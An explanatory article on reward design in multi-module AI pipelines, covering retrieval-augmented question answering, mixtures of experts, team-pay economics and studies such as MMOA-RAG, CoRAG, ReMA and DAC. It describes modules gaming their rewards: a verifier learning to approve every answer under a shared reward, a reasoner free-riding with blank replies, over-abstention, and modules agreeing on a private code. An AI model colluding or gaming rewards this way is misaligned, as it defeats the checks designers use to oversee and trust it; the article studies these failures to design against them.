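# Cooperative and competitive designs for AI pipelines made of several modules

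## What it means for the modules of one AI system to cooperate or compete

Many AI systems are pipelines of modules, in which the output of one module is the input of the next. In a common arrangement for answering questions, a retriever finds evidence, a generator uses it to write an answer, and a verifier judges the answer. The designer chooses what to reward each module for. The modules cooperate if they are all rewarded for a good final result, but the generator and verifier compete if the verifier is rewarded for rejecting answers and the generator for getting them accepted. The choice of rewards shapes what the modules learn to do, including some behavior the designer did not intend.

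### One question and three modules

Suppose a customer asks an electronics shop's website how many days she has to return a laptop she bought in the summer sale. The shop's documents include a general returns page, which allows 30 days, and a page of sale terms, which allows 14. The retriever searches the documents and selects the few passages that best match the question. The generator, a language model, receives the question and these passages and writes that she has 14 days. The verifier receives the question, the passages and the answer, and accepts or rejects the answer.

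Engineers call the first two steps retrieval-augmented generation, in which the language model writes from retrieved documents rather than from its training alone. The shop can change its terms without retraining the model, and a reader can check the answer against the passage. But the generator depends heavily on the retriever. If the retriever returns only the general page, the generator will probably write "30 days", and a verifier that compares the answer with the passages will accept it because the passage supports it. The better response would be abstention, which means refusing to answer because the evidence is insufficient. The shop cannot tell from the customer's complaint alone which module to blame. Working out how much each module contributed to a joint success or failure is called the credit assignment problem.

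A reward is a number that scores a module's output, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In reinforcement learning, the module produces many outputs, and the training program scores each one and adjusts the module's weights (the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Because the program uses only the score, an output that scores well becomes more likely even if the designer would dislike it. The modules may be separate models, or one model that does each job in turn under different instructions. If they are one model, they share their weights, so training for one job also changes how the model does the others.

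### Three kinds of game

Game theorists call a situation a game when each participant's reward depends on the others' choices as well as its own. In a shared-reward game between a generator and a verifier, their rewards $r_G$ and $r_V$ are always equal, so anything that helps one helps the other equally. In a zero-sum game, $r_G + r_V = 0$, so each module gains exactly what the other loses. A game in which the rewards always total 1 is equivalent, because adding a constant to a module's reward doesn't change its incentives. A mixed game includes both shared and opposed rewards. For example, a retriever and a generator might share a reward for correct answers while another module is rewarded for misleading them.

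Practical designs are often looser than these definitions. A design counts as cooperative if raising one module's reward also raises the others' rewards, or at least does not lower them. For example, the retriever could be rewarded for finding the sale terms and the generator for stating the right number of days. Their rewards would differ, but neither module would gain from the other's mistakes. A design counts as competitive if any module gains when another fails, even if the gains and losses do not cancel out.

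All of this concerns rewards during training, which are easy to confuse with the roles a developer assigns by prompt when the system runs. A developer can instruct an ordinary language model to act as a ruthless reviewer and find flaws in an answer. The model will write criticism, but it receives no reward for it, its weights don't change, and no other module is penalized. How well it reviews depends on its earlier training, which may not have involved an opponent. Conversely, a verifier trained against an adversarial generator may check the work of a helpful one after deployment.

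Competition between modules that do the same job differs from competition between modules that do different jobs. If three generators each answer the customer's question and the pipeline keeps the best answer, they compete to be selected, but a better answer from any of them improves the result. When a pipeline sets a generator against a verifier, which does a different job, one succeeds at its job by making the other fail.

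### A verifier that earns more by judging badly

A small calculation shows how far a plausible reward can lead a verifier astray. Suppose the generator answers 70% of questions correctly and stays as it is while the verifier learns. The designer could reward the verifier for accepting answers, for rejecting them, or for agreeing with an answer key that records which answers are right. Its average reward per question is then:

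| What the verifier does | Reward for accepting | Reward for rejecting | Reward for agreeing with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every answer correctly | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Accepts everything | 1.0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Suppose first that the generator also receives the verifier's reward for accepting. Each module then earns 0.7 with a perfect verifier and 1.0 with a verifier that accepts everything, so training pushes the verifier towards approving whatever it sees. This shared reward can seem sensible because the shop wants answers that pass inspection. But it leads to collusion in the sense that matters for pipelines, where modules raise their rewards together while defeating the purpose of the reward. Collusion needs no intent, and this kind of over-approval has occurred in the training of a model that served as both generator and verifier.

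Giving the two modules opposing rewards does not solve the problem. If the verifier earns 1 for each rejection and the generator earns 1 for each acceptance, the game is constant-sum, and the verifier does best by rejecting everything. The generator then earns 0 for good and bad answers alike, so its reward provides no training signal.

Only the answer key makes perfect judgement the policy with the highest reward, at 1.0 against 0.7 for accepting everything. The key is an external check, a signal that the modules cannot alter. The advantage of judging perfectly over accepting everything equals the share of wrong answers, here 0.3. If the generator improved to 95% accuracy, accepting everything would score 0.95, and the verifier could gain only 0.05 by learning to spot errors. The designer could compensate by giving wrong answers more weight. A more serious difficulty is that for many questions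 nobody has a key. The choice between cooperation and competition then has to provide some of the incentive to judge accurately that the key would have provided.

Mutual information gives a way to measure what such a verifier's verdicts are worth. It measures, in bits, how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Let $X$ be the right answer to a yes-or-no question, with both answers equally likely, and let $Y$ be a one-symbol message from another module. If the message is 1 for every yes and 0 for every no, only two combinations of answer and message occur, each with probability ½. Each contributes ½ · log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = ½, so the total is one bit. If a coin toss decides the message, all four combinations have probability ¼ and every logarithm is zero, so the message gives no information about the answer.

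Reversing the code, so that 0 means yes and 1 means no, leaves the mutual information at one bit. It depends on how well someone who knows the code could recover the answer, not on whether an outsider could read the message. Modules with a shared reward can therefore settle on a private code, as the two modules of one text classifier did.

By this measure, a verifier that accepts every answer provides zero bits of information about whether an answer is correct, and so does one that rejects every answer, although each earns the full reward under one of the rules above. Perfect verdicts on the 70% generator provide about 0.88 bits. This is less than one bit because someone who knew only that the generator is usually right could already guess part of the outcome.

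### An early choice between blending and competing

The choice between cooperation and competition is older than language models. In 1991, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues expressed it as two error functions in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*. When a single neural network is trained on several subtasks, what it learns for one can interfere with what it has learned for another. To address this, they used several small "expert" networks that all receive the same input, and a gating network that sets how much each expert counts in each case.

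Let $d$ be the desired output, $o_i$ the output of expert $i$, and $p_i$ the proportion that the gating network gives that expert, with the proportions adding up to 1. Earlier work, including some by Jacobs, had compared the desired output with a blend of all the experts:

$$E_{\text{blend}}=\Big\lVert d-\sum_i p_i\,o_i\Big\rVert^2$$

Jacobs and colleagues replaced this with an error that compares each expert with the target separately and then averages the results:

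$$E_{\text{compete}}=\sum_i p_i\,\lVert d-o_i\rVert^2$$

The two formulas look nearly alike but behave differently, as an example with single numbers shows. Suppose the target is 10 and two equally weighted experts output 6 and 12. The blend is 9, which is 1 too low. Gradient descent changes each output slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Since raising either output raises the blend, the first expert moves up from 6, towards the target, and the second moves up from 12, away from it. If the weights stay equal and both outputs rise by the same amount, training ends at 7 and 13, where the blend is 10 and the error is zero, although neither expert outputs 10.

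In *Mixtures of Experts*, a set of lecture slides, Hinton presents the same situation as a reason to distrust averaging. He warns that training the average can overfit badly, so that the system fits its training cases closely but does poorly on new ones.

Under the competitive error, each expert's correction depends on its own distance from 10, so the first output rises and the second falls toward that target. At the same time, the gating network adjusts the experts' proportions. The first expert's squared error of 16 is above the weighted average of 10, so its proportion shrinks, while the second expert's squared error of 4 is below the average, so its proportion grows. Because the proportions add up to 1, one can grow only if the other shrinks. In this sense the experts "compete rather than cooperate", as Jacobs and colleagues put it.

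There is a wrinkle. The competitive error corrects an expert in proportion to its distance from the target, so with equal weights the worse expert receives the larger correction, twice as large in this example. If the experts are supposed to specialise, that is backwards. For their experiments Jacobs and colleagues used a third function,

$$E_{\text{log}}=-\log\sum_i p_i\,e^{-\frac12\lVert d-o_i\rVert^2}$$

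which scales each correction by how well the expert fits the case relative to the others. With outputs of 6 and 12, more than 99% of that weight falls on the second expert. It learns the case, and the first stays almost unchanged and available for cases that suit it better.

They tested the method on distinguishing four vowels spoken by 75 people, using 50 speakers for training and 25 for testing. Mixtures of four and eight experts needed an average of 1,124 and 1,083 passes through the training data, compared with 2,209 and 2,435 for ordinary single networks. Every system reached 90% accuracy on the test speakers, so competition sped up training but did not improve accuracy. In every simulation, all but two or three experts ended with a weight of practically zero.

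A harder test with ten vowels did show a gain in accuracy. In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton (1991) reported an error rate on new speakers of 15.1% for the mixture and 23.3% for a single network when both received only the basic sound frequencies. However, both experiments compared competing experts with one undivided network. Neither tested the same experts trained on the blended error, which would isolate the effect of competition.

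Two features of this work limit how well it applies to pipelines. First, the experts compete for cases within the same job, but all the networks are trained to reduce one common error, so none benefits from a worse final output. Second, the competitive error requires each expert to produce the whole output by itself. A retriever only supplies passages, which a generator must turn into an answer, so a designer cannot simply compare each module's output with the target and let the better module take over.

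### What economists found about teams and opponents

Economists have studied the same choice for people who work for one employer. The classic objection to shared pay is free-riding, which Holmstrom (1982) analysed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* for the case where nobody can observe individual effort. Suppose two partners can each do an hour of work that adds 10 to their joint income, and each would need 6 to make up for the effort. Both hours are worth doing. But if the partners split the income equally, each receives only 5 for their own hour, so neither does the work.

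An uneven split does not help. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of notes on Holmstrom's article, gives the general proof, which the numbers above illustrate. When income falls, nobody knows who shirked, so both partners' pay must fall, and by at least 6 each to deter either of them. That requires a total cut of 12, but income has dropped by only 10, and a rule that always pays out exactly what the team earned can cut pay by no more than that. The solution is to stop paying out everything. If each partner gets 7 when income reaches 20 and nothing when it falls short, working is worthwhile for each as long as the other works. The money left over goes to someone outside the partnership, which Holmstrom saw as a reason for firms to separate ownership from labour.

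The strict result does not carry over to trained modules, because a reward in training is a number, not a sum of money to divide. The designer can credit the retriever and the generator with the full 10 each. Modules also have no reason to save effort unless the designer penalizes them for something like the length of their output. The uncertainty about which module did what does carry over. If the retriever misses the sale terms and the generator correctly guesses "14 days" anyway, a shared reward credits the retriever for a failed search.

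*Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024) surveys five decades of later work on when an employer should pay agents for their joint results and when it should pay each for outdoing the other. It uses a model of two agents whose effort the employer cannot see. Joint pay is best when one agent's effort raises the other's chance of success and their results are otherwise independent. When one agent's effort lowers the other's chance, as with two retailers selling the same product to the same customers, the employer should pay each for outdoing the other. A retriever and a generator seem to be an example of the first case, since good passages make a correct answer more likely.

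Comparing two agents is also more useful when the same luck affects both. Two generators working on the same question face the same difficulty, so comparing them removes that difficulty from the score. An employer learns nothing by comparing two agents whose results are unrelated. Holmstrom's article had already linked the value of monitoring to how informative it is.

The survey finds a weakness in each scheme. Under relative pay, both agents would be better off if neither made an effort, so they have a reason to collude. Under joint pay, working may be worthwhile for one agent only if the other works too, so both can get stuck idle, as the two partners above could under the bonus scheme. Fleckinger and colleagues show that in a production line where each agent can see what the previous one did, and where the efforts strongly reinforce each other, later agents need larger bonuses. Early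 agents can be given less because they already have a reason to work: if they shirk, the next agent will too. This result applies to agents that observe effort and respond to it, which a generator that only receives a few passages may not do.

The best-known economic argument for opposition is that it gives agents a reason to look for evidence on both sides. Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) considers a decision for which evidence may exist on both sides, with investigators whose pay depends on what is decided. A single investigator who has found evidence for one side has little reason to look for evidence on the other, because the two findings would cancel out and leave the decision-maker where she would have been with no evidence. If there are two advocates, each paid when the decision goes their way, both have a reason to search. *Partisan Advocates*, which extends the model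 to pay that depends on the information an agent provides, also finds that partisan agents are cheaper to hire than impartial ones.

Opposition can help get information disclosed as well as found. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) studies senders who choose what experiments to run before an audience and have exactly opposed interests in what the audience learns. When the truth is one of two possibilities, the audience fully learns it in every equilibrium (a state of play in which no sender gains by changing course alone), provided that at least one sender has a nontrivial interest in what the audience learns. Senders in this kind of model can choose what to investigate but cannot falsify the result. A language model can invent quotations, so a verifier that hears two opposed generators has this protection only if it can check their quotations against the documents.

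## Question answering with one shared reward or with a reward for each role

According to the economic models, a retriever and a generator should share a reward, because good passages make a correct answer more likely. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to a longer pipeline. Their system, MMOA-RAG, uses Wikipedia to answer questions, many of which need facts from two articles. For example, to answer what the conference in which the Vermont Catamounts men's soccer team plays was called from 1988 to 1996, a system has to find out which conference that is and then what its name used to be.

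### Four modules and one score

MMOA-RAG starts with a query rewriter, which turns the question into one or more simpler sub-questions. A retriever then finds ten passages in total, five for each sub-question if there are two. A selector reads the passages and outputs the numbers of the useful ones, and a generator writes an answer from those. Chen and colleagues train every module except the retriever, which is harder to fit into reinforcement learning. For the retriever, they use an existing search model called Contriever. The three trained modules share the weights of one language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and each has its own prompt.

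The shared reward is the F1 score of the final answer, which measures its overlap with the answer key. Precision $P$ is the share of the answer's words that appear in the key, and recall $R$ is the share of the key's words that appear in the answer:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The correct answer to the Vermont question is "the North Atlantic Conference". Scoring programs usually ignore articles, so "North Atlantic Conference" scores 1. "Yankee Conference" is wrong, but one of its two words matches one of the three counted words in the correct answer, so $P$ = ½, $R$ = ⅓ and F1 = 0.4. Partial credit is useful when an answer is nearly right, but here it gives all three modules a reward of 0.4 for a wrong answer.

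Each module can also lose points for breaking rules about its output. The rewriter loses 0.5 for asking more than four sub-questions, the selector loses 1 for repeating a passage number or breaking the output format, and the generator loses 0.5 for an overlong answer. These penalties are usually zero, and no module gains from another's penalty, so the design remains cooperative.

Training begins with a warm start, in which the model learns to imitate example outputs for each job. The rewriter's examples come from an earlier project and the generator's from the answer keys. The selector's examples required labels for which passages were useful. Labels from advanced models such as GPT-4o gave disappointing results, so Chen and colleagues used a crude rule that counts a passage as useful if it shares any word with the question or the answer, ignoring common words like "the". The warm start teaches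 the model what each job's output should look like, so reinforcement learning has fewer possibilities to explore.

After the warm start, joint training runs the whole pipeline on a question, scores the answer, and uses that score as the reward for the sub-questions, the selector's list and the answer. A second model, the critic, predicts the score. The update makes each module's output more likely if the actual score is higher than predicted, and less likely if it is lower. A penalty term discourages the model from drifting far from its warm-start version. Because the modules share weights, every update changes all three.

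Before joint training, the rewriter turned the Vermont question into one sub-question about which conference the team plays in. None of the ten retrieved passages contained the conference's old name. The selector kept eight of them, and the generator incorrectly answered "Yankee Conference". After joint training, the rewriter added a second sub-question about the conference's name from 1988 to 1996. The retriever then found a passage on the America East Conference that gives the old name, the selector kept only that passage, and the generator answered correctly. The rewriter made the decisive change, because the selector could not have found the old name in the original ten passages.

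### What joint training added

Chen and colleagues compared MMOA-RAG with eight alternatives built on the same language model. The F1 scores, here as percentages, were:

| Dataset | Best alternative | MMOA-RAG after warm start | MMOA-RAG after joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 46.49 | 44.69 | 48.29 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 44.51 | 42.97 | 46.40 |
| AmbigQA | 45.92 | 46.71 | 48.59 |

Joint training added about 3.5 points on the first two datasets, whose questions need several steps, and 1.9 on AmbigQA, whose questions mostly need one. These gains are clearer evidence for joint training than the lead over the alternatives, because they come from comparing the same pipeline before and after, and because the warm start alone had already beaten every alternative on AmbigQA. However, they do not isolate the effect of sharing the reward, because joint training also replaced imitation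 with reinforcement learning. Isolating it would require training the same modules by reinforcement learning on separate rewards.

The experiments also don't cover competition, since none of the eight alternatives sets one module against another. Chen and colleagues cite an adversarially trained system in their survey of related work but don't test it.

MMOA-RAG's lead shrank when the trained systems were tested with better retrievers. With BGE, it beat the best alternative by only 0.68 points on HotpotQA and 0.32 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Replacing Contriever with BGE raised a plain fine-tuned pipeline's score on HotpotQA from 44.49 to 54.32 with no further training, nearly three times the gain from joint training. The shared reward helped the pipeline make better use of a weak retriever, but it could not train the retriever itself, which had the most room for improvement.

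### Modules that add little or stop contributing

A shared reward goes to every module when the answer is good, whether or not the module helped. In MMOA-RAG, the selector helped least. When Chen and colleagues left one module at a time out of the joint training, the pipeline always did worse, but leaving out the selector hurt least. A pipeline with no selector at all scored 47.94 on HotpotQA, only 0.35 below the full system, although the gap on AmbigQA was about one point. Chen and colleagues explain that the generator had learned to ignore irrelevant passages by itself, so the selector had less to do.

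In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem*, Song, Long and Chang (2026) found a similar imbalance between a reranker and a generator, which they had set out to treat as equals. The reranker scores the retrieved passages for relevance and passes the best ones to the generator. In an ordinary pipeline, a poor passage at the top of the ranking can spoil the answer even if the right one is just below it. Song and colleagues therefore trained both modules on one reward, which is 1 if the response contains the correct answer and 0 otherwise. Their system, CoRAG, uses a separate model for each module because they worry that different jobs would interfere with each other in one set of weights.

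During training, the generator received only one passage per question so that the shared reward could be used to train the reranker. If the answer was right, that passage received the credit. The program averaged each passage's successes over the training rounds, converted the averages into noisy labels of good or bad, and trained the reranker to give higher scores to passages labeled good.

CoRAG was trained only on PopQA, a set of questions with short factual answers. It reached 71.2% accuracy there, compared with 66.2% for InstructRAG, the strongest trained alternative. On Natural Questions, which it had not trained on, it scored 72.4% to InstructRAG's 65.7%. The measure is lenient, because a response counts as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it. With GPT-4o as the judge, both systems' PopQA scores fell by about five points and CoRAG's lead stayed the same. CoRAG did worse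 than InstructRAG on ASQA, where an answer has to combine several sources. Song and colleagues attribute this to the single-answer questions it trained on. The generator may also have lacked practice at combining passages, because it saw only one at a time in training.

They then exchanged each trained module for its original version:

| Reranker | Generator | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
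|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 65.83 | 63.21 | 74.97 | 49.72 |
| Trained | Original | 66.26 | 62.46 | 75.00 | 50.00 |
| Original | Trained | 70.12 | 69.77 | 80.76 | 56.05 |
| Trained | Trained | 71.26 | 72.49 | 81.00 | 58.26 |

With the original generator, the trained reranker changed scores by less than one point in either direction. With the trained generator, it added between 0.2 and 2.7 points. Nearly all of the improvement came from training the generator. Song and colleagues suggest that a generator able to cope with a poor ranking puts less pressure on the reranker to improve. Consistent with this, shuffling the passages lowered their generator's accuracy on Natural Questions only from 72.46 to 72.10, but lowered that of InstructRAG's generator from 64.45 to 61.49. The reward carries little information about the order of the passages if that order hardly affects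 the answer.

The reranker may have helped more during training than afterwards. A generator trained alone scored 66.54 on PopQA, but the jointly trained generator scored 70.12 even with the original reranker. Perhaps a reranker that changes during training gives the generator a wider range of passages to train on, though nobody has tested this.

These swaps show a module that adds little at the end of training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, measured a module whose contribution shrank during training. They studied ReMA, a system for mathematics in which a planning module and a reasoning module take turns. The planner breaks the problem down and comments on progress, and the reasoner does the calculations. Both use the same weights and earn a shared reward for a correct final answer. To measure a message's influence, Zhang and colleagues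 blocked the model's attention to it and recorded how much the predicted next message changed.

Before training, both modules had substantial influence. After training, the reasoner had much less influence than the planner, and it often returned blanks or repeated what the planner had written. Training did not improve accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems. Accuracy went from 75.0% to 74.4%, a difference of three problems.

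Zhang and colleagues trace much of the problem to one term in the training formula, which divides the update for each exchange by its number of turns. If a two-turn exchange and a four-turn exchange both end in a correct answer, each turn gets a weight of ½ in the first and ¼ in the second, so training reinforces the shorter exchange more strongly. Exchanges with blank or copied replies tended to be short early in training, so this term unintentionally reinforced such replies.

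The argument is less convincing for failed exchanges. Zhang and colleagues write that the formula penalizes short failures less than long ones, but dividing by a smaller number should make the penalty per turn larger. Their remedies give the diagnosis some independent support. Removing the division reduced the imbalance but did not end it. An instruction against trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6%. Accuracy reached 78.4% with the full repair, which removed the division, rewarded messages for their measured influence, and rewarded the reasoner for discarding its earlier work when a fresh start helped.

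Free-riding under a shared reward also occurs in systems other than ReMA. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a review, lists it as one of five recurring failures.

### When a good search earns nothing

A shared reward can also penalize a module that worked correctly. Suppose the retriever in the electronics shop finds the sale terms, but the generator misreads them and writes "30 days". Both modules receive a reward of 0, and training makes the successful search less likely. If the search fails but the generator guesses the right answer, training makes the failed search more likely.

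Over many questions, these errors partly cancel out. Suppose the generator answers correctly 60% of the time with the right page and 20% of the time without it. Good searches then earn 0.6 on average and bad ones 0.2, so the reward still favours good searching, even though four in ten good searches earn nothing. This helps explain how MMOA-RAG could improve with a shared reward. But if the generator reads poorly and answers correctly only 25% of the time with the right page, the difference falls to 0.05. The retriever then needs far more examples to learn to search well, because of the generator's poor reading.

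When the generator is given the wrong page, it should abstain. But an abstention shares no words with the answer key, so it scores 0, while a guess occasionally scores higher. Although MMOA-RAG prompts its generator not to share false information if it does not know the answer, the reward favours guessing.

*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2026) introduces DAC ("Divide and Cooperate"), a system designed to correct both errors. Its searcher makes up to four searches, each returning three passages, and decides when it has enough. Its generator receives all the passages and either answers or abstains by writing "unknown".

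Three yes-or-no judgements determine the rewards. Let $s$ be 1 if the evidence is sufficient to answer the question, $a$ be 1 if the answer is correct, and $v$ be 1 if the generator abstains. Each is otherwise 0. The searcher and the generator earn

$$r_S=s(1-v),\qquad r_G=s\,a+(1-s)\,v$$

The searcher earns 1 if the evidence is sufficient and the generator attempts an answer. The generator earns 1 for answering correctly from sufficient evidence or for abstaining when the evidence is insufficient. The last column shows what both would earn from a shared reward for correct answers:

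| Evidence | Generator's output | Searcher's reward | Generator's reward | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient | Wrong answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sufficient | Abstention | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient | Correct answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Insufficient | Wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient | Abstention | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The searcher now keeps its reward if the generator misreads the sale terms, but earns nothing if the generator abstains although the terms are there. In the second case the searcher still loses out because of the generator's failure, but this pushes it towards passages that the generator can use at its current level. As the generator improves, the searcher starts to earn rewards for harder passages too.

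Park and colleagues also reward the searcher for each search separately. After every search, they run the generator on the evidence so far and use the change in $r_S$ as the reward. If the generator abstains after the first search but attempts an answer from sufficient evidence after the second, the second search earns 1. If a third search then adds a confusing page and the generator abstains again, the third search earns −1.

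The two rewards are not perfectly aligned. A generator that reads sufficient evidence correctly 60% of the time earns an average of 0.6 when the search succeeds, but it can earn 1 by abstaining when the search fails. DAC is therefore slightly competitive by the strict test of whether any module gains when another fails, although Park and colleagues present it as cooperative. The generator cannot exploit this directly, because it acts after the search is over and earns nothing for abstaining on sufficient evidence.

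All of this depends on an external check of whether the evidence is sufficient. In their experiments, Park and colleagues used string matching, which counts the evidence as sufficient if any passage contains the correct answer from the answer key. For the laptop question, a page promising delivery within "14 days" would pass, while a page allowing returns for "two weeks" would fail. The evidence also counts as sufficient if the generator's answer matches the key. A lucky guess after a failed search therefore earns both modules 1 instead of the 0 in the table, so part of the credit problem remains.

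### What the separate rewards achieved

Park and colleagues trained DAC on two question sets and tested it on seven, with abstention switched off so that every system had to answer. They scored answers by exact match, which gives no credit for partial overlap. On average, DAC answered 42.3% correctly with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 40.3% for the next-best system, and 47.2% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 45.6%. The next-best system with both models was DART, which trains separate components for reasoning and searching on the final outcome. Search-R1, a single model that does both jobs, matched DART with Qwen3-8B. This comparison also included no competitive designs.

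Some of DAC's lead over DART came from differences in setup. When Park and colleagues gave both the same warm start and the same kind of trainable components, the lead on Qwen3-8B narrowed from 1.6 points to 0.9.

Both of DAC's modules did better than Search-R1. On Qwen3-8B, DAC's searcher retrieved passages sufficient to answer 60.2% of questions, compared with 58.1% for Search-R1, as judged by a separate language model. Given the passages that Search-R1 had found, DAC's generator answered 46.8% of questions correctly and Search-R1 answered 45.6%. Using a language model to judge sufficiency matters here because a string match could have favored DAC, which was trained on it, unlike the rival systems.

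The most informative experiment changed only the searcher's reward. Rewarding the searcher for correct final answers, as a shared reward would, slowed its improvement and lowered the average score on Qwen3-8B by 1.6 points, which is DAC's entire lead over its rivals. Rewarding it for sufficient evidence alone, regardless of abstention, lowered the average by 2.2 points. The search improved quickly, but the generator did not keep up with the evidence it received.

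The ranking of the two alternatives is uncertain. Much of the 2.2-point loss came from Bamboogle, where the score fell by 8.8 points, or 11 of only 125 questions. Without Bamboogle, the order reverses, with an average loss of about 1.2 points for the sufficiency reward and 1.5 for the correctness reward. DAC's own reward is the best of the three with or without Bamboogle.

Park and colleagues also examined questions where the searcher had found sufficient evidence but the generator had abstained. They kept the generator fixed and gave it evidence from later versions of the searcher. The generator then abstained less and gave more correct answers. The searcher had evidently learned to find evidence that was easier to use, which was the purpose of the reward.

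In DAC's main experiments the searcher and generator shared one set of weights, as the modules of MMOA-RAG do. Chen and colleagues had argued that sharing is safe with only three modules, because instability tends to appear with larger numbers. Park and colleagues compared shared and separate weights by training small add-ons to a frozen model, either one for both jobs or one for each. The shared add-on did slightly better early in training, but the separate ones finished ahead by 1.3 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.4 on Qwen3-8B. Sharing can apparently reduce accuracy without making training unstable. It is not yet known whether this also holds when all the weights are trainable.

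### Why the generator abstained too often

Paying for abstention creates a new way to go wrong. Suppose the generator cannot tell whether the evidence is sufficient and puts the probability at $p$. If it answers correctly from sufficient evidence with probability $c$, the formulas give it an expected reward of $pc$ for answering and $1-p$ for abstaining. Abstaining pays better whenever

$$p<\frac{1}{1+c}$$

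With $c$ = 0.6, the generator should abstain unless it assigns a probability of at least 62.5% to the evidence being sufficient. For a weaker generator, with $c$ = 0.25, the threshold rises to 80%. So the generator that most needs training on difficult evidence has the strongest incentive to abstain when it gets such evidence. When it abstains, the searcher also loses the reward for finding that evidence.

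Park and colleagues call this over-abstention. To reduce it, they train the generator on more evidence that is difficult but known to be answerable. They take a set of passages that already suffices, add three that are irrelevant or only loosely related, and train on the enlarged set as well as the original. The added passages look plausible because they come from a search for the original question. The enlarged set is still sufficient because it contains the original passages, so only a correct answer earns the reward.

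Without these examples, the generator more often abstained when it should have answered, and the average score on Qwen3-8B fell by 2.6 points. That loss is larger than the loss from either change to the searcher's reward, and it would put DAC a point below the best competing methods. The score fell even though abstention was off during testing, because the generator had avoided difficult evidence in training and had not learned to read it.

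Park and colleagues explain the repair with a simplified model in which every set of evidence has a difficulty between 0 and 1. The generator picks a threshold $\theta$, answers if the difficulty is at most $\theta$, and abstains otherwise. Apart from a constant factor, its expected reward is

$$U(\theta)=\alpha\,(1-F_I(\theta))+\beta\,C_H(\theta)+\gamma\,C_S(\theta)$$

The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ reflect how much of the training data is insufficient evidence, ordinary sufficient evidence and sufficient evidence with added noise. $F_I(\theta)$ is the share of insufficient evidence that the generator mistakenly accepts. $C_H(\theta)$ and $C_S(\theta)$ are the rates at which the generator answers correctly from ordinary and noisy sufficient evidence, respectively.

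Raising the threshold lowers the reward from the first term and increases it from the other two. Suppose that no ordinary sufficient evidence is harder than some level $b$. Without noisy examples, $\gamma$ is 0, and raising the threshold above $b$ adds only insufficient evidence. The best threshold therefore never exceeds $b$, however well the generator could have answered from harder evidence. With enough noisy examples above $b$ that the generator can sometimes answer, the best threshold rises above $b$. Park and colleagues prove that a finite weight $\gamma$ is always enough to achieve this.

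They also present a special case as a game between three players. The generator first commits to a threshold for accepting evidence. A helpful searcher then supplies sufficient evidence that the generator will accept, settling on the easiest, while a "sneaky" searcher supplies sufficient evidence hard enough to make it abstain, settling on the hardest. Suppose the generator answers correctly from the hardest evidence with probability $c$, and noisy and insufficient examples have weights $\gamma$ and $\alpha$. The generator does best to accept everything when $\gamma c>\alpha$ and only the very easiest evidence when $\gamma c<\alpha$. If it is right half of the time on the hardest evidence, accepting everything is best only when noisy examples have more than twice the weight of insufficient ones.

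DAC adds irrelevant passages instead of training a module to act as the sneaky searcher. This gives the generator some of the benefit of an opponent, but Park and colleagues suggest training a real one for tasks where suitable noise is hard to find. Irrelevant passages are also a milder test than passages that contradict each other or mislead, which other designs use in training.

The model explains the incentive but does not predict the results of training. It assumes accurate labels for whether the passages are sufficient to answer the question, which string matching does not provide. It also treats the generator's reading ability as fixed, although training is meant to improve it, and ignores how the searcher responds. The measured rise in justified answers is consistent with the model, but also with the simpler explanation that practice on noisy passages makes any generator a better reader.

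After the repair, the generator abstains mostly on questions it would get wrong. When Park and colleagues forced the Qwen3-8B generator to answer questions on which it had abstained, it got 10.9% right, compared with 53.8% on the questions it had chosen to answer. A shop could respond to an abstention by searching again or passing the customer to a member of staff. For systems that must always answer, about 100 more training steps that rewarded the generator only for correct answers raised the average by another 0.7 points.

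## A text classifier whose two modules agreed on a private code

A shared reward sometimes left one module in the question-answering systems with little to do. It can also lead two active modules to score well while defeating the designer's purpose. This happened in selective rationalization, a method meant to show why a text classifier reached its decision. A selector picks a few words from a text, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Because the predictor sees nothing else, the selected words, known as the rationale, should explain the decision.

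### Words that should explain a rating

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced the design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* and tested it on beer reviews whose writers had rated each beer's appearance, smell and other aspects from 0 to 5 stars. In one review that gives five stars for appearance, the selector should pick "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" as the rationale. The training data contain only reviews and ratings, and don't mark which words the selector should pick.

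Let $y$ be the rating for one aspect, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $\hat y(z)$ be the predictor's estimate from the selected words. The selector sets $z_t=1$ for each word it picks and $z_t=0$ for the rest. Lei and colleagues train both modules to minimize the average of

$$\big(\hat y(z)-y\big)^2+\lambda_1\sum_t z_t+\lambda_2\sum_t|z_t-z_{t-1}|$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises every selected word, and the third penalises each time a selection starts or stops, which favours phrases over scattered words. Only the selector can affect these two penalties, but the design is still cooperative. The program trains the selector with a form of reinforcement learning, using a few sampled selections for each review.

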